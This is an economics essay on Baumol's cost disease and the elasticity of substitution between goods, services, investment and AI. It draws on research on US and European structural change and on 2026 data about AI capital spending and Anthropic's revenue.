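In 2003 Jack Triplett and Barry Bosworth of the Brookings Institution announced that Baumol's disease had been cured. Their evidence was that labour productivity in American services had grown about as fast as in the rest of the economy after 1995. But Duernecker and colleagues still calculate a loss of 0.26 points of TFP growth in the decade after 1999. The two findings are compatible because the average for services combines industries that were improving rapidly with others that were hardly improving, and the drag depends on which of them gain share.

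The loss shrank to 0.13 points in the 2010s, which Duernecker and colleagues take as a sign that the problem isn't getting progressively worse. The loss depends on how far shares have moved since the base period, and on how much faster productivity grows in the industries that lost share than in those that gained it. Goods hadn't regained their old share by the 2010s. The loss fell because the gap in productivity growth narrowed, partly because goods producers were improving more slowly. The smaller loss therefore doesn't show that shares have stopped mattering, and a technology that widened the gap could increase the loss again.

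### Fast-improving services have held their share

Services now make up about four fifths of the US economy, so the future drag depends mainly on what happens within services. Duernecker and colleagues divide 37 service industries into progressive ones, whose labour productivity grew faster than the services average, and stagnant ones. Productivity in the progressive group, which includes airlines, telecommunications, and wholesale and retail trade, grew by 2.35 per cent a year between 1947 and 2019, faster than the 2.05 per cent in goods. Productivity in the stagnant group, which includes hospitals, schools, government, restaurants and real estate, grew by only 0.33 per cent a year.

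These averages imply that a shift within services is a larger risk to growth than the further decline of goods production. If the remaining fifth of the economy that produces goods disappeared, and services kept growing at their average rate of 1.24 per cent, aggregate growth would fall by about 0.16 percentage points. If stagnant services then replaced all the progressive ones, it would fall by another 0.9 points.

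But stagnant services stopped gaining share of services' value added around 1970, even though their price relative to progressive services rose faster after that than before. If the two groups were complements, the faster price increase should have raised the stagnant share more quickly, so Duernecker and colleagues conclude that they are substitutes. Rising incomes still shift spending towards stagnant services, but since 1970 substitution towards progressive services has roughly offset this.

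They also find support for the income effect in American household surveys from 1999 to 2015. When a household's total spending rises by 1 per cent, its spending on goods rises by about 0.75 per cent, on progressive services by 1.01 to 1.07 per cent, and on stagnant services by 1.06 to 1.18 per cent.

In their model, these two effects limit Baumol's slowdown. If stagnant services had nearly taken over the economy and their productivity stopped growing, incomes would stop rising too, and the income effect that had favoured stagnant services would disappear. Progressive services would still be getting cheaper, so people would switch back to them. Stagnant services can therefore take over only if their productivity grows fast enough to keep incomes rising. The 2019 revision projects that structural change will reduce productivity growth over the next half century by about half as much as it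 did over the last.

The evidence for substitution is suggestive, but I would not call it strong enough to carry a forecast far outside past experience.

It comes largely from one change in trend, around 1970, when income growth also slowed, so σ need not be far above 1. Industries also moved between the two groups. When Duernecker and colleagues sorted the 37 industries separately for the first and second halves of the period, 11 had moved from progressive to stagnant and 4 had moved the other way. These 15 industries made up about a fifth of services' value added. If a progressive industry's productivity growth slows, as Baumol expected for products with a stagnant component, switching to it no longer speeds up growth.

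Measurement is a smaller problem for the projection than one might expect. Measured productivity is falling in seven of the 37 industries, including restaurants. Duernecker and colleagues suggest that if expensive restaurants replace cheap ones, statisticians may count the extra staff but miss the better meals. If stagnant services have in fact been improving faster than the data show, a shift toward them slows growth less than projected.

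### Europe since 1995

Hennessy and colleagues, of Ireland's Department of Finance and Economic and Social Research Institute, applied Nordhaus's tests to 16 sectors in European countries between 1995 and 2020. As in the United States, prices rose more slowly and real output grew faster where productivity grew faster. But nominal output also grew faster in those sectors, the opposite of what Baumol predicted. If this is right, fast-improving sectors in Europe gained share over this period.

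There are two reasons to doubt this result. First, the regressions include a separate constant for each sector, which removes the sector's average growth over the whole period, so they mostly compare a sector's good years with its bad ones. Second, productivity and revenue tend to rise together in a good year, whatever happens to the sector's share over several decades.

The other reason is that the coefficients are inconsistent with each other. Growth in labour productivity is growth in real output minus growth in hours, so the coefficients for real output and hours should differ by almost exactly 1. They differ by 0.83 in the full sample and 0.60 in the six core countries, but the coefficients for nominal output and hours differ by 0.97 and 0.98. We would see this pattern if the productivity figures were calculated from output at current prices. In that case, a sector that merely raised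 its prices would appear more productive, and the link between productivity and nominal output would largely result from how productivity was measured.

The finding that Europe suffered almost no drag on productivity growth is better supported. Hennessy and colleagues held sector shares at their 1995 levels and found that aggregate productivity would have grown at nearly the same rate. Most sectors' shares of gross output had barely changed, so shifts between sectors could do little to slow growth. Jochen Hartwig's earlier study of ten European countries from 1970 to 2005 did find a slight drag.

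Employment has shifted between sectors more than output has. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* reports that services employed about 70 per cent of workers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2020, up ten percentage points from 1995. A quarter of all workers were in education, health and government. The European results partly fit this pattern, since hours worked generally grew more slowly in sectors where labour productivity grew faster.

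### Other reasons why services are expensive

Services such as health care and education may have become so expensive partly because of regulation, monopoly or subsidies, not just slow productivity growth. If these other causes explain most of the increase, the services' rising shares of spending are weaker evidence of what happens when other sectors improve.

Helland and Tabarrok measured regulation using the text of the US federal code and found little relation between how much regulation an industry faces and how fast its prices rise. They found a weak relation between market concentration and price increases, but it disappeared when they excluded tobacco, petroleum and coal products. Their measure of regulation misses state licensing and local planning law, which matter a great deal in medicine, schooling and construction.

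They also argue that higher costs alone would lead people to buy less, but Americans have bought more education and health care as prices rose. Between 1980 and 2007, public schools increased their staff from 10 to 12.5 per 100 students while real spending per student doubled. This is good evidence against waste or regulation as the sole cause of rising prices. It is weaker evidence against subsidies, which encourage people to buy more and can also push up prices if supply is limited.

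Car repair is a better test of the subsidy explanation, because governments do little to subsidise it. Since 1950 the real price of a new car in the United States has halved, while the price of maintaining one has risen by 75 per cent. Legal and accounting services have more than tripled in price. Subsidies may have added to the rise in medical and college prices, but services without large subsidies have become more expensive too.

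Part of the increase comes from graduates' pay, which has risen faster than other workers' pay in the United States. Baumol left this out of his model by assuming that pay rises equally everywhere. Helland and Tabarrok found the largest price increases in industries that combined slow productivity growth with a highly educated workforce. Hospitals and universities would therefore have become more expensive even if their productivity had grown as fast as the average for other services.

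The Baumol effect also doesn't explain some high prices. A subway line costs two to ten times as much to build in New York or Los Angeles as in cities in other rich countries. Helland and Tabarrok blame inefficient union contracts and a legal system that gives many parties a veto. Slow productivity growth in construction can't be the main reason, since the real cost of building homes has risen by only about 40 per cent since 1950.

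### How general is the pattern?

Fast-improving industries reliably become cheaper, but they don't reliably lose share. In securities trading, for example, measured labour productivity grew by 2.68 per cent a year after the Second World War, more than twice the average for services. Yet the industry's share of US GDP grew several-fold between 1980 and the 2008 financial crisis, as trading became cheaper and people traded far more.

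The loss of share is clearest between broad categories, such as goods and services, that can't easily replace each other. It is much weaker among services, where demand has responded more to price. In the United States since the Second World War, these shifts together lowered annual TFP growth by about 0.24 points from the 0.81 per cent it would otherwise have been, a reduction of roughly 30 per cent. That is large enough to matter for living standards over several decades, but productivity growth in broad sectors differed by only a point or two a year during that period. The historical estimates of σ are too close to 1 to settle how much share a sector would lose if it improved ten times faster than the rest.

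## Why has investment spending moved toward fast-improving producers?

Historically, investment has fit the shrinking-share argument worse than any other part of the economy. It covers spending on things that last and help produce other things, such as buildings, machines, vehicles, software, and research and development (R&D). The share of American investment produced by service industries rose from about a fifth in 1947 to about two fifths in 2020. Services also gained share in consumption, where they became more expensive relative to goods. But the services that count as investment are mostly software and R&D, which became cheaper relative to buildings and machines.

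The main evidence comes from *Structural Change in Production Networks and Economic Growth* (Gaggl, Gorry and vom Lehn, 2026), which concludes that investment spending has been moving towards the producers that improve fastest. Baumol feared the opposite for the economy as a whole.

### Separate prices for separate uses

Gaggl and colleagues follow 40 US sectors from 1947 to 2020. They count farming, mining, construction and manufacturing as goods and nearly everything else as services, and leave out three energy sectors because their prices swing widely. They divide each group's output into consumption, investment and intermediate inputs, the products such as steel or banking services that other firms use up in production.

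A sector's official price index covers all its output, whether buyers use it for consumption or investment. Gaggl and colleagues therefore start from the prices of 68 consumer products and 30 investment products, and use government tables to work out which sectors made each one. In 1997, for example, Americans spent $167 billion on new motor vehicles. Car makers produced 71 per cent of that value, retailers 22 per cent, and wholesalers, hauliers and others the rest. Car prices therefore count mostly towards the price of consumer goods and partly towards the price of consumer services.

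The national accounts give no such product prices for intermediate inputs. But a sector's overall price index is an average across consumption, investment and intermediate use, so removing the first two leaves the price of intermediates. The results almost exactly match the government's producer prices for the years when those exist.

| Use | Price of services relative to goods | Services' share of spending, 1947–2020 | Estimated σ between goods and services |
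|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | rose | up about 20 points | 0.28 |
| Intermediate inputs | rose | up more than 35 points | 0 to 0.52 |
| Investment | fell | up about 20 points | 1.8 to 4.1 |

Earlier researchers missed the falling price because investment is a small part of what service industries sell, about 5 per cent of their output compared with 21 per cent for goods industries. Even in professional and technical services, which produce more investment than any other service industry, it averages only 22 per cent of output. That sector includes software developers and research laboratories, but also lawyers and vets. Legal fees have risen sharply since 1959, while the prices of software and R&D have hardly risen.

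Suppose the price of a sector's investment products stays flat while the price of everything else it sells rises by 4 per cent a year. If investment is 22 per cent of its output, the sector's price index rises by about 3.1 per cent a year. Applying that index to software would make software seem to be getting more expensive. Finer sector data don't solve the problem. When Gaggl and colleagues repeated the exercise with price indexes for their 40 sectors, the price of services used as investment still seemed to rise faster than that of investment goods.

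### How prices reveal substitutes

If services' share of investment rises, σ is above 1 if their relative price fell and below 1 if it rose. When the share goes from 20 to 40 per cent, spending on services relative to goods rises 2.7-fold. If the relative price of services fell by 39 per cent, σ must be about 3, meaning that firms responded to the lower price by buying far more. If the relative price rose 2.7-fold, σ would be zero, and firms would have paid more for the same mix of goods and services.

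Gaggl and colleagues build a growth model with six kinds of producer, one for goods and one for services in each of the three uses. Every producer combines labour, capital and intermediate inputs, and buys its own mix of goods and services as capital. Gaggl and colleagues choose the values of σ that best reproduce how spending changed as prices changed. These values differ between producers, so the table gives ranges.

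The model also separates an industry's own progress from the cost of its supplies. Service producers buy many services from one another, and those have become expensive. Software and R&D producers must therefore have improved faster than one would infer from their prices. In the model, their TFP grows much faster than that of consumer goods producers, although the two groups' prices have moved similarly.

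With these values of σ, spending on intermediate inputs gradually concentrates in the slowest-improving producers, while investment spending concentrates in the fastest-improving ones. Aggregate growth can therefore slow down or speed up, depending on which shift is stronger.

### The case for complements

Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2021), in *Structural Change in Investment and Consumption*, had already shown that services were taking a growing share of investment, but they reached the opposite conclusion about σ. They used one price for all goods and one for all services. By that measure, services got more expensive as their share grew, so goods and services look like complements. In the working paper, Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2018) fit the data best with little substitution between goods and services in either investment or consumption.

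In Herrendorf and colleagues' model, the sector with the slowest TFP growth eventually absorbs all resources, including those that make capital. This result is more pessimistic than Ngai and Pissarides's, in which progress in manufacturing keeps raising investment.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a service. Herrendorf and colleagues trace value added back through the supply chain, so the trucking and accounting that go into a machine count as services within investment. By that definition, services made up more than half of US investment by the end of their data. In Gaggl and colleagues' model, trucking and accounting are intermediate inputs, and goods and services are complements there too. The substantive disagreement is over software and R&D, for which product prices are better evidence than an index that also covers lawyers' fees.

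### The contribution to American growth

To measure what each group of producers contributed, Gaggl and colleagues run their model with TFP growing in that group alone. The table gives the resulting growth in GDP per worker as a percentage of actual growth:

| TFP grows only among producers of | 1960–80 | 1980–2000 | 2000–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 43% | 52% | 94% |
| Intermediate inputs | 29% | 55% | −4% |
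| Consumption | 39% | 12% | 54% |

The columns don't add up to 100 because progress in one group changes the effect of progress in another. So the 94 per cent doesn't mean that only 6 per cent of growth since 2000 came from elsewhere.

Investment producers' share of growth in GDP per worker rose from 43 per cent in 1960–80 to 94 per cent after 2000, but their contribution less than doubled, from about 0.6 to a little over 1 percentage point a year. The rest of the increase in their share came from slower total growth. GDP per worker grew by about 1.5 per cent a year in the first period and only about 1.2 per cent in the second, a slowdown that Gaggl and colleagues attribute largely to stagnation among producers of intermediate inputs.

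These figures reflect both faster progress within investment industries and the movement of spending between them. To isolate the movement, Gaggl and colleagues set σ to 1 within investment, which keeps the spending shares of goods and services fixed. Growth in GDP per worker would then have been 1 per cent lower in 1960–80, 2 per cent lower in 1980–2000 and 20 per cent lower after 2000. The 20 per cent reduction equals about 0.23 percentage points a year, roughly twice as much as the shift towards slow-improving consumer services reduced growth over the same years in their model.

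Gaggl and colleagues then project growth by assuming that each producer's TFP keeps growing at its average rate for 2010–20. In their projection, growth in GDP per worker rises from 0.66 per cent a year in 2032 to 0.87 per cent in 2070. If σ within investment were 1 or 0, growth would be lower and would decline over the period. They measure GDP with an index very close to the official one, so the rise doesn't result from the choice of units, unlike the constant growth in Ngai and Pissarides's model.

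### Capital accumulates

Progress in making investment goods has a larger effect on growth than you would expect from investment's share of spending. A better way of making machines gives every industry more machines, including the industry that makes them, while a better way of making restaurant meals only gives people more meals.

The two-sector model that Duernecker and colleagues use to compare measures of GDP shows the size of the effect. Suppose capital receives a third of income and investment is 20 per cent of spending. If TFP in the investment sector grows one percentage point faster, the growth identity alone adds 0.2 points to GDP growth. But over time capital also grows faster, by 1/(1 − ⅓) = 1.5 points. That extra capital raises growth in consumption by a third as much, or 0.5 points, even if consumption producers have no new technology of their own. In the long run GDP growth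 rises by

0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7 points,

three and a half times as much as the spending share alone would imply.

Economists call progress that makes capital goods cheaper relative to consumption investment-specific technical change. This progress seems to have sped up in the United States. Duernecker and colleagues report that the price of consumption relative to investment rose by 0.63 per cent a year in 1955–75, 1.46 per cent in 1975–95 and 2.33 per cent in 1995–2015. These figures don't depend on any division between goods and services, so they are evidence, independent of the estimates of σ, that the role of investment producers has grown.

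The multiplier depends on capital's share of income. If capital received two thirds instead of one third, the same extra point of TFP growth would add 3 points to capital growth and 2 to consumption growth. The multiplier is larger still in models where capital reproduces itself with little or no labour. With a constant capital share, though, a steady improvement in investment technology raises the growth rate only once.

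### How secure is the estimate of σ?

Gaggl and colleagues infer σ from long trends in prices and spending, so their estimate includes the effect of anything else that made firms want more software and R&D. Firms may have bought more software partly because programmers invented new uses for it, which would have raised spending even at constant prices. In the earlier example, a 39 per cent fall in relative price and a doubling of services' share gave a σ of about 3. If new uses explain half of the shift in spending (in logarithms), σ is about 2. If they explain all of it, σ is 1, and cheaper software did not raise services' share of investment spending.

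Goods and services could be complements within investment only if new uses explained more than the whole shift, which is possible but a demanding condition. Gaggl and colleagues also estimate σ above 1 when they fit the model to shorter periods, although the estimates vary in size. I think the evidence is fairly good that σ exceeds 1 but poor for any particular value.

The prices are also uncertain. Firms do much of their R&D for their own use, so it has no market price, and statisticians estimate one largely from its costs. If they miss improvements in researchers' productivity, R&D has become cheaper than they estimate. The same change in spending would then have come from a larger fall in price, which would lower the estimate of σ but not bring it below 1. For example, if the relative price of software and R&D fell by 62 per cent instead of 39, σ would be about 2.

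An error in the other direction would be more damaging, because if statisticians missed enough of the improvement in machines, the relative price of software and R&D might not have fallen. Gaggl and colleagues check this in two ways: they adjust equipment prices for quality, and they compare software with equipment alone. The relative price of services falls in both cases.

The second check matters because "investment goods" include products as different as buildings and computers. Construction produced 36 per cent of US investment on average between 1947 and 2019, while computer and electronics makers produced 6.5 per cent. A shift from goods to services within investment is therefore partly a shift away from buildings, and it doesn't show that every fast-improving kind of capital gained a larger share of investment spending.

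### From mild acceleration to takeoff

Output per worker takes about 80 years to double at 0.87 per cent a year, the fastest growth in the projection. Substitution within investment can move spending towards the fastest-improving producers, but if TFP growth stays constant, it can't make investment technology improve faster than those producers' own technology. A takeoff would need those producers to start improving much faster.

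The effect of faster productivity growth in software and R&D would depend heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between these and other capital goods. If TFP growth in software and R&D jumped to 20 per cent a year, while other capital producers improved by 1 per cent, and software and R&D began with 40 per cent of investment spending, TFP in investment as a whole would grow by 8.6 per cent a year at first. With a σ of 3, the software and R&D share would rise to 97 per cent within ten years, and TFP growth in investment would reach 19.4 per cent. With a σ of zero, the share would fall to 9 per cent over the same period, and TFP growth in investment would fall to 2.7 per cent.

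The first outcome leaves only 3 per cent of investment spending for buildings, vehicles and machines, including the computers that run the software. The current AI boom has required heavy spending on chips, data centres and power supplies. Firms were able to substitute software for some other capital as services rose from a fifth to two fifths of investment, but the remaining buildings and machines are probably harder to replace. If so, σ would fall as software's share rose, and growth in investment technology would level off well below 19.4 per cent.

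## Are computers and AI taking a smaller or a larger share of the economy?

Computers account for a smaller share of American income than they did in 2000, although they have improved faster than almost any other kind of capital. Meanwhile, capital spending by five large technology companies, mostly on AI data centres, has roughly quadrupled relative to US GDP since 2022. The two trends cover different years and measure different things, so both can be true, but they seem to imply values of σ on opposite sides of 1.

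### The income that computers earn

Jones and Tonetti chart the share of income in the US private business sector that goes to information technology. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published the underlying data in 2024, so they don't cover most of the AI boom.

Computing equipment's share of income is rK/PY, where K is the quantity of equipment, r is what a unit earns in a year, and PY is the sector's output at current prices. Most firms own their computers rather than rent them, so nobody observes r directly. Statisticians estimate it from the annual cost of owning the equipment, which is the return investors require plus the value the equipment loses. If a server costs $10,000, loses 30 per cent of its value in a year, and investors require an 8 per cent return, it must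 earn $3,800. In a firm that produces $100,000 of output a year, that server's income share is 3.8 per cent.

Much of the computing business falls outside this measure. It counts programmers' wages as labour income, even though most computers would be useless without programmers. It also excludes phones and laptops that people buy for private use, because they aren't part of the business sector. As hardware gets cheaper, programmers tend to account for more of the cost of computing, so computing as a whole may have kept its share even as the hardware's share fell.

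### What the decline implies about σ

Firms use far more computing power than in 2000, but its price has dropped so much that they spend a smaller share of output on it. In his lecture slides, Jones says that "rapid price declines dominate". He and Tonetti regard this as what one would expect if σ is below 1.

They also cite estimates of σ between capital and labour in general, which are 0.3 in a literature survey and 0.4 to 0.7 in two recent papers. They treat these as upper limits for σ between tasks, because firms can also replace labour by automating new tasks. In their own growth model, they set σ at 0.3.

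Taken alone, the decline in computers' share of income is too slow to support a σ as low as 0.3. If, for illustration, the relative price of computing had fallen by 15 per cent a year for 25 years, a σ of 0.3 would have reduced that share from 4.3 to 0.3 per cent. With the same price decline, the actual fall to 3.0 per cent would imply a σ of about 0.9.

Jones and Tonetti's framework can explain the difference, because each new task firms gave to computers raised the computers' share. In that case σ could still be 0.3, but new uses would have made the ratio of computers' income to other income about twelve times what it would otherwise have been.

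These explanations have different implications for AI's share of the economy. If σ is 0.9 and new uses played little part, further price falls will slowly reduce the share. If σ is 0.3, the share depends on whether new uses spread faster than prices fall, and a technology that can take on many new tasks at once could gain share for years.

The fall in computers' share of income is compatible with the earlier finding that firms shifted investment towards software and R&D as these became cheaper. That finding compares software with other capital goods, such as buildings, while computers' share of all income also depends on how easily they replace labour.

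### Capital spending on AI

The most careful comparison of AI investment with the size of the economy comes from Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. They add up capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, mostly from company filings:

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
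| Capital spending | $155bn | $226bn | $381bn | $755bn | $1,090bn |
| Relative to US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Relative to US private fixed investment | 3.3% | 4.3% | 7.1% | 13.7% | 19.2% |

For comparison, investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5 per cent of GDP in the late 1990s.

Wachter and Wachter warn that these ratios are approximate. The companies report worldwide spending, while the GDP figure covers only the United States. The totals also include warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing. If the $155 billion spent in 2022 represents this ordinary business, the increase since then, about 1.9 per cent of GDP in 2026, is a better guide to AI spending. On the other hand, the totals omit xAI and several smaller data-centre companies, which together spent about $38 billion in 2025.

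Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts more than $210 billion of spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, slightly more than the $690 billion in Wachter and Wachter's earlier estimate. Adding Oracle's $65 billion would bring the total to about 2.5 per cent of GDP.

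The US national accounts measure investment in the US rather than worldwide, but they don't separate AI from other computing. According to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026), real investment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent in information-processing equipment and 9.6 per cent in software in the third quarter of 2026.

These rates are adjusted for price changes, so they don't directly show whether either category gained share. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the accounts, estimated nominal GDP growth at 5.6 per cent in *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Equipment's share of spending therefore rose unless its prices were falling at an annual rate of more than 23 per cent. Software's share would have stayed constant if its prices were falling at about 4 per cent.

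Software price estimates are uncertain. On 25 November BEA raised its estimate of third-quarter real GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 per cent. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) reports that software led the upward revision to investment, mainly because the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its software prices. Revising a price index doesn't change how much firms spent on software, so spending shares are the safer guide here.

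AI's share of American spending is also larger than its share of American output. A chip made in Taiwan counts as US investment when an American data centre buys it, but statisticians subtract it as an import when calculating output. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, notes that a surge in imports of computer chips and other AI-related goods held down third-quarter growth.

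### Falling prices and rising revenue

Capital spending shows what companies expect AI to earn. Revenue is better evidence of what customers will pay, and the accounts that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed in October 2026 for its planned stock-market listing are unusually informative. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) gives the annual figures, and Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) gives the second quarter separately:

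| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39bn | annual accounts |
| 2025 | $4.59bn | annual accounts |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3bn | interim accounts, which US rules don't require companies to audit |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6bn | part of the first-half figure |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.8bn | press report, unaudited |

The last figure comes from IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* (2026), which attributes it to a Business Insider report of what the company told prospective investors. If it is right, Anthropic's sales were running at about $67 billion a year, or 0.2 per cent of US GDP, though some of its customers are abroad.

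Adding up the revenue of AI companies would exaggerate their share of the economy. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and cloud companies such as Google and Amazon also count the part they receive as revenue.

Prices are harder to establish than revenue because AI companies often replace their models. A useful price measure has to hold capability fixed, just as a car price index tries to hold quality fixed. Research cited in *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth* (Martens, 2024) found that the cost of a computation halved every 2.1 to 2.5 years between 2016 and 2022, a fall of roughly a quarter each year. Better algorithms also reduced the computing needed for a given result, so the price of a fixed capability probably fell faster than the cost of a computation.

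Over roughly the same years, the cost of training the most advanced models grew about 2.5-fold annually. Because the price of computing fell by about a quarter a year, this implies that developers used about 3.4 times as much computing each year as the year before.

Revenue growth alone doesn't give a credible estimate of σ, because revenue can grow for reasons other than lower prices. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier. If lower prices explained the whole increase, a 90 per cent fall in the price of a given capability would imply a σ of about 2.1, while a 50 per cent fall would imply a σ of about 4.8.

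### Why spending can rise as prices fall

At least four explanations fit a rising share of spending on AI. They have different implications for what happens if prices keep falling.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Likely path of AI's spending share |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic demand: σ is above 1 | After a price cut, existing users spend more on an unchanged product | keeps rising |
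| Early adoption | Most growth comes from new customers, and spending by established ones levels off | rises until most potential users have adopted, then falls if σ is below 1 |
| Better products | Spending jumps when a more capable model appears, without a price cut | rises while developers keep adding new uses |
| Investment ahead of income | Capital spending grows faster than sales to final customers | falls if sales disappoint and investors withdraw |

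Anthropic's customer figures give some evidence on early adoption. The number of customers that paid at least $100,000 over twelve months rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026, so many large buyers were new. But Kahawatungu also reports net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, which means existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier, an increase that new customers can't explain.

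Growth among existing customers doesn't show that demand is elastic. A company that bought Claude for ten programmers in 2025 and a thousand in 2026 counts as an existing customer, although most of its users are new. It may also have bought more because newer models could do more kinds of work. Separating these effects from the effect of lower prices would take data on how much work each user gives to an unchanged model before and after a price cut, ideally one that applied to only some customers.

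The evidence on whether investment is running ahead of income is mixed. At Anthropic, income has been catching up with costs. Its computing costs in the first half of 2026 were about four times those of a year earlier, while its revenue was 14 times as high, so its revenue per dollar of computing costs rose from about $0.50 to $1.80.

The companies that build the data centres, by contrast, are putting a larger share of their cash into capital spending. The Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026) puts capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $497 billion in the first nine months of 2026, almost equal to the cash their businesses generated. In the same months of 2025, their cash exceeded their capital spending by $144 billion. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) reports that Alphabet's cloud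 revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, but that the company as a whole spent $9.1 billion more than it took in. Customers are clearly paying for much of this capacity, but the companies could not keep building this fast for long on their current income.

A few years of rising spending can be misleading, as the years around 2000 show. If the relative price of computing fell by 15 per cent a year, the rise in computers' income share from 3.7 to 4.3 per cent over about five years would imply a σ of 1.2, and the later fall to 3.0 per cent would imply a σ of about 0.9. An economist with data only for the late 1990s would have expected computers to keep gaining share as they got cheaper.

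Computers may not have earned all the income attributed to them at the peak. The usual method assumes that each kind of capital in an industry earns the same rate of return, even if firms bought more equipment than demand justified. Computers' measured share of income will therefore probably rise again when the statistics cover the AI boom, whether or not the new data centres turn out to be profitable.

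### What investors would have to be right about

Wachter and Wachter use companies' spending on AI to estimate how productive it will become. They assume that companies invest until the last dollar earns just enough to provide a 15 per cent return and cover the equipment's 25 per cent annual loss in value. Every $100 of AI capital must then earn $40 a year.

On these assumptions, the five companies' capital would grow from about $620 billion in 2022 to $1.4 trillion at the end of 2026 and $2.2 trillion a year later. The income this capital would have to earn would rise from about 1.0 per cent of US GDP to 1.8 per cent and then 2.7 per cent. That increase of 1.7 percentage points is larger than the fall in computers' income share since 2000, though some of the capital is abroad and some is buildings.

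To justify investment of $2,452 billion over the four years from 2024 to 2027, Wachter and Wachter calculate that productivity in the AI sector must have risen by a factor of about 2.7. They then suppose that a further jump of the same size has a 50 per cent chance of arriving in each of two years, 2029 and 2030:

| Further jumps | Probability | AI's share of output | Total addition to GDP by 2030 | Average addition per year |
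|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 8% | 5% | 0.8 points |
| One | 50% | 19% | 20% | 2.8 points |
| Two | 25% | 39% | 58% | 8.3 points |

(The AI sector starts at 3.1 per cent of output. The yearly figures are simple averages over seven years. With compounding, the last would be 6.8 per cent.)

Wachter and Wachter call the last case "singularity", but its growth rate is far below the 30 per cent a year that counts as explosive growth. They hold the output of the rest of the economy fixed, so these figures measure only the AI sector's contribution.

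We can't use the model to predict whether AI's share will rise, because it assumes that AI doesn't get cheaper relative to other products. It adds the AI sector's output to the rest of the economy's dollar for dollar, however much AI the economy produces, which in effect makes AI and all other products perfect substitutes. After three jumps, the AI sector produces nearly 20 times as much as at the start, and its share of output rises almost in proportion.

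If σ were 0.5 and a sector with 3.1 per cent of spending became 20 times as productive, its share would fall to 0.7 per cent instead of rising, and total output would rise by 5 per cent instead of 58. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that growth would eventually reach a limit if AI and physical production are complements. They say their model allows for this by including a chance that no further jump occurs.

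The first jump is better supported than the later ones. Investors care about revenue, so the prices they expect to charge already affect how much they invest. If companies are spending rationally, they must expect an AI share of roughly 8 per cent. The sizes and probabilities of the later jumps are assumptions.

Companies may also misjudge how much to invest. Wachter and Wachter point to the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s, which telecommunications companies built for demand that didn't arrive. Competition can cause overbuilding even when the technology works. If five companies each expect to win most of the same market, together they will build more than it needs. Cautious managers might instead invest too little, in which case the productivity gain would be larger than the model estimates.

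The model predicts that AI-sector output will rise from about $870 billion a year before the boom to $2.3 trillion by the end of 2027, so the prediction can soon be checked against data. Some of the increase could come from the five companies' ordinary cloud business, which is counted as part of the sector. But an increase of $1.5 trillion is more than 20 times Anthropic's reported annual rate of sales in the third quarter of 2026.

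### How much AI spending can productivity gains support?

Martens, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, starts from a plausible gain in productivity and asks how much investment it could pay for, whereas Wachter and Wachter take the investment as given and ask how productive AI must be.

Writing in October 2024, he extended the trend in costs to project AI investment of $2.5 trillion a year by 2030 and $250 trillion by 2035. The second figure exceeds world output, so growth at that rate has to stop before then. (He describes the first as 7 per cent of world GDP, but on his own numbers it is 7 per cent of world investment and less than 2 per cent of GDP.) The 2030 figure no longer looks far-fetched, because spending would need to grow by 32 per cent a year from Wachter and Wachter's estimate for 2027 to reach it, much less than its recent rate.

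Martens then calculates how large an economy would have to be for $1 trillion of AI investment to break even, assuming AI raises productivity by 3 per cent in the 90 per cent of the economy outside the digital sector, which adds 2.7 per cent to GDP. If AI companies could collect the entire gain, they would need an economy of $37 trillion. If they collected half and their customers kept the rest, they would need one twice as large, about the size of all the advanced economies combined.

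He concludes that productivity in these economies would have to grow by 3 per cent a year, twice the current rate, to sustain the trend in costs to 2030. That doesn't follow directly from the calculation, because a gain in productivity can last. If AI made the advanced economies permanently 3 per cent more productive, half of the gain would cover $1 trillion of spending every year. Faster growth is necessary only if the spending keeps rising.

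If spending rose to $2.5 trillion by 2030, AI would have to make these economies more than 7 per cent more productive by then. Over four years, that is about 1.8 percentage points a year on top of the current 1.5, close to Martens's figure.

LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre companies could spend up to $1.163 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the cash they will generate. Martens thinks AI's share of GDP will keep rising until economic, political or social pressures slow investment, and he considers a freeze possible.

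How soon those pressures arrive depends on how much AI raises productivity. Acemoglu estimates that it will do so by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. If AI companies collected half of that gain across the advanced economies, it would support only about $250 billion of AI spending a year. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend almost three times as much in 2026.

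## Can growth still explode if each automated task takes a shrinking share?

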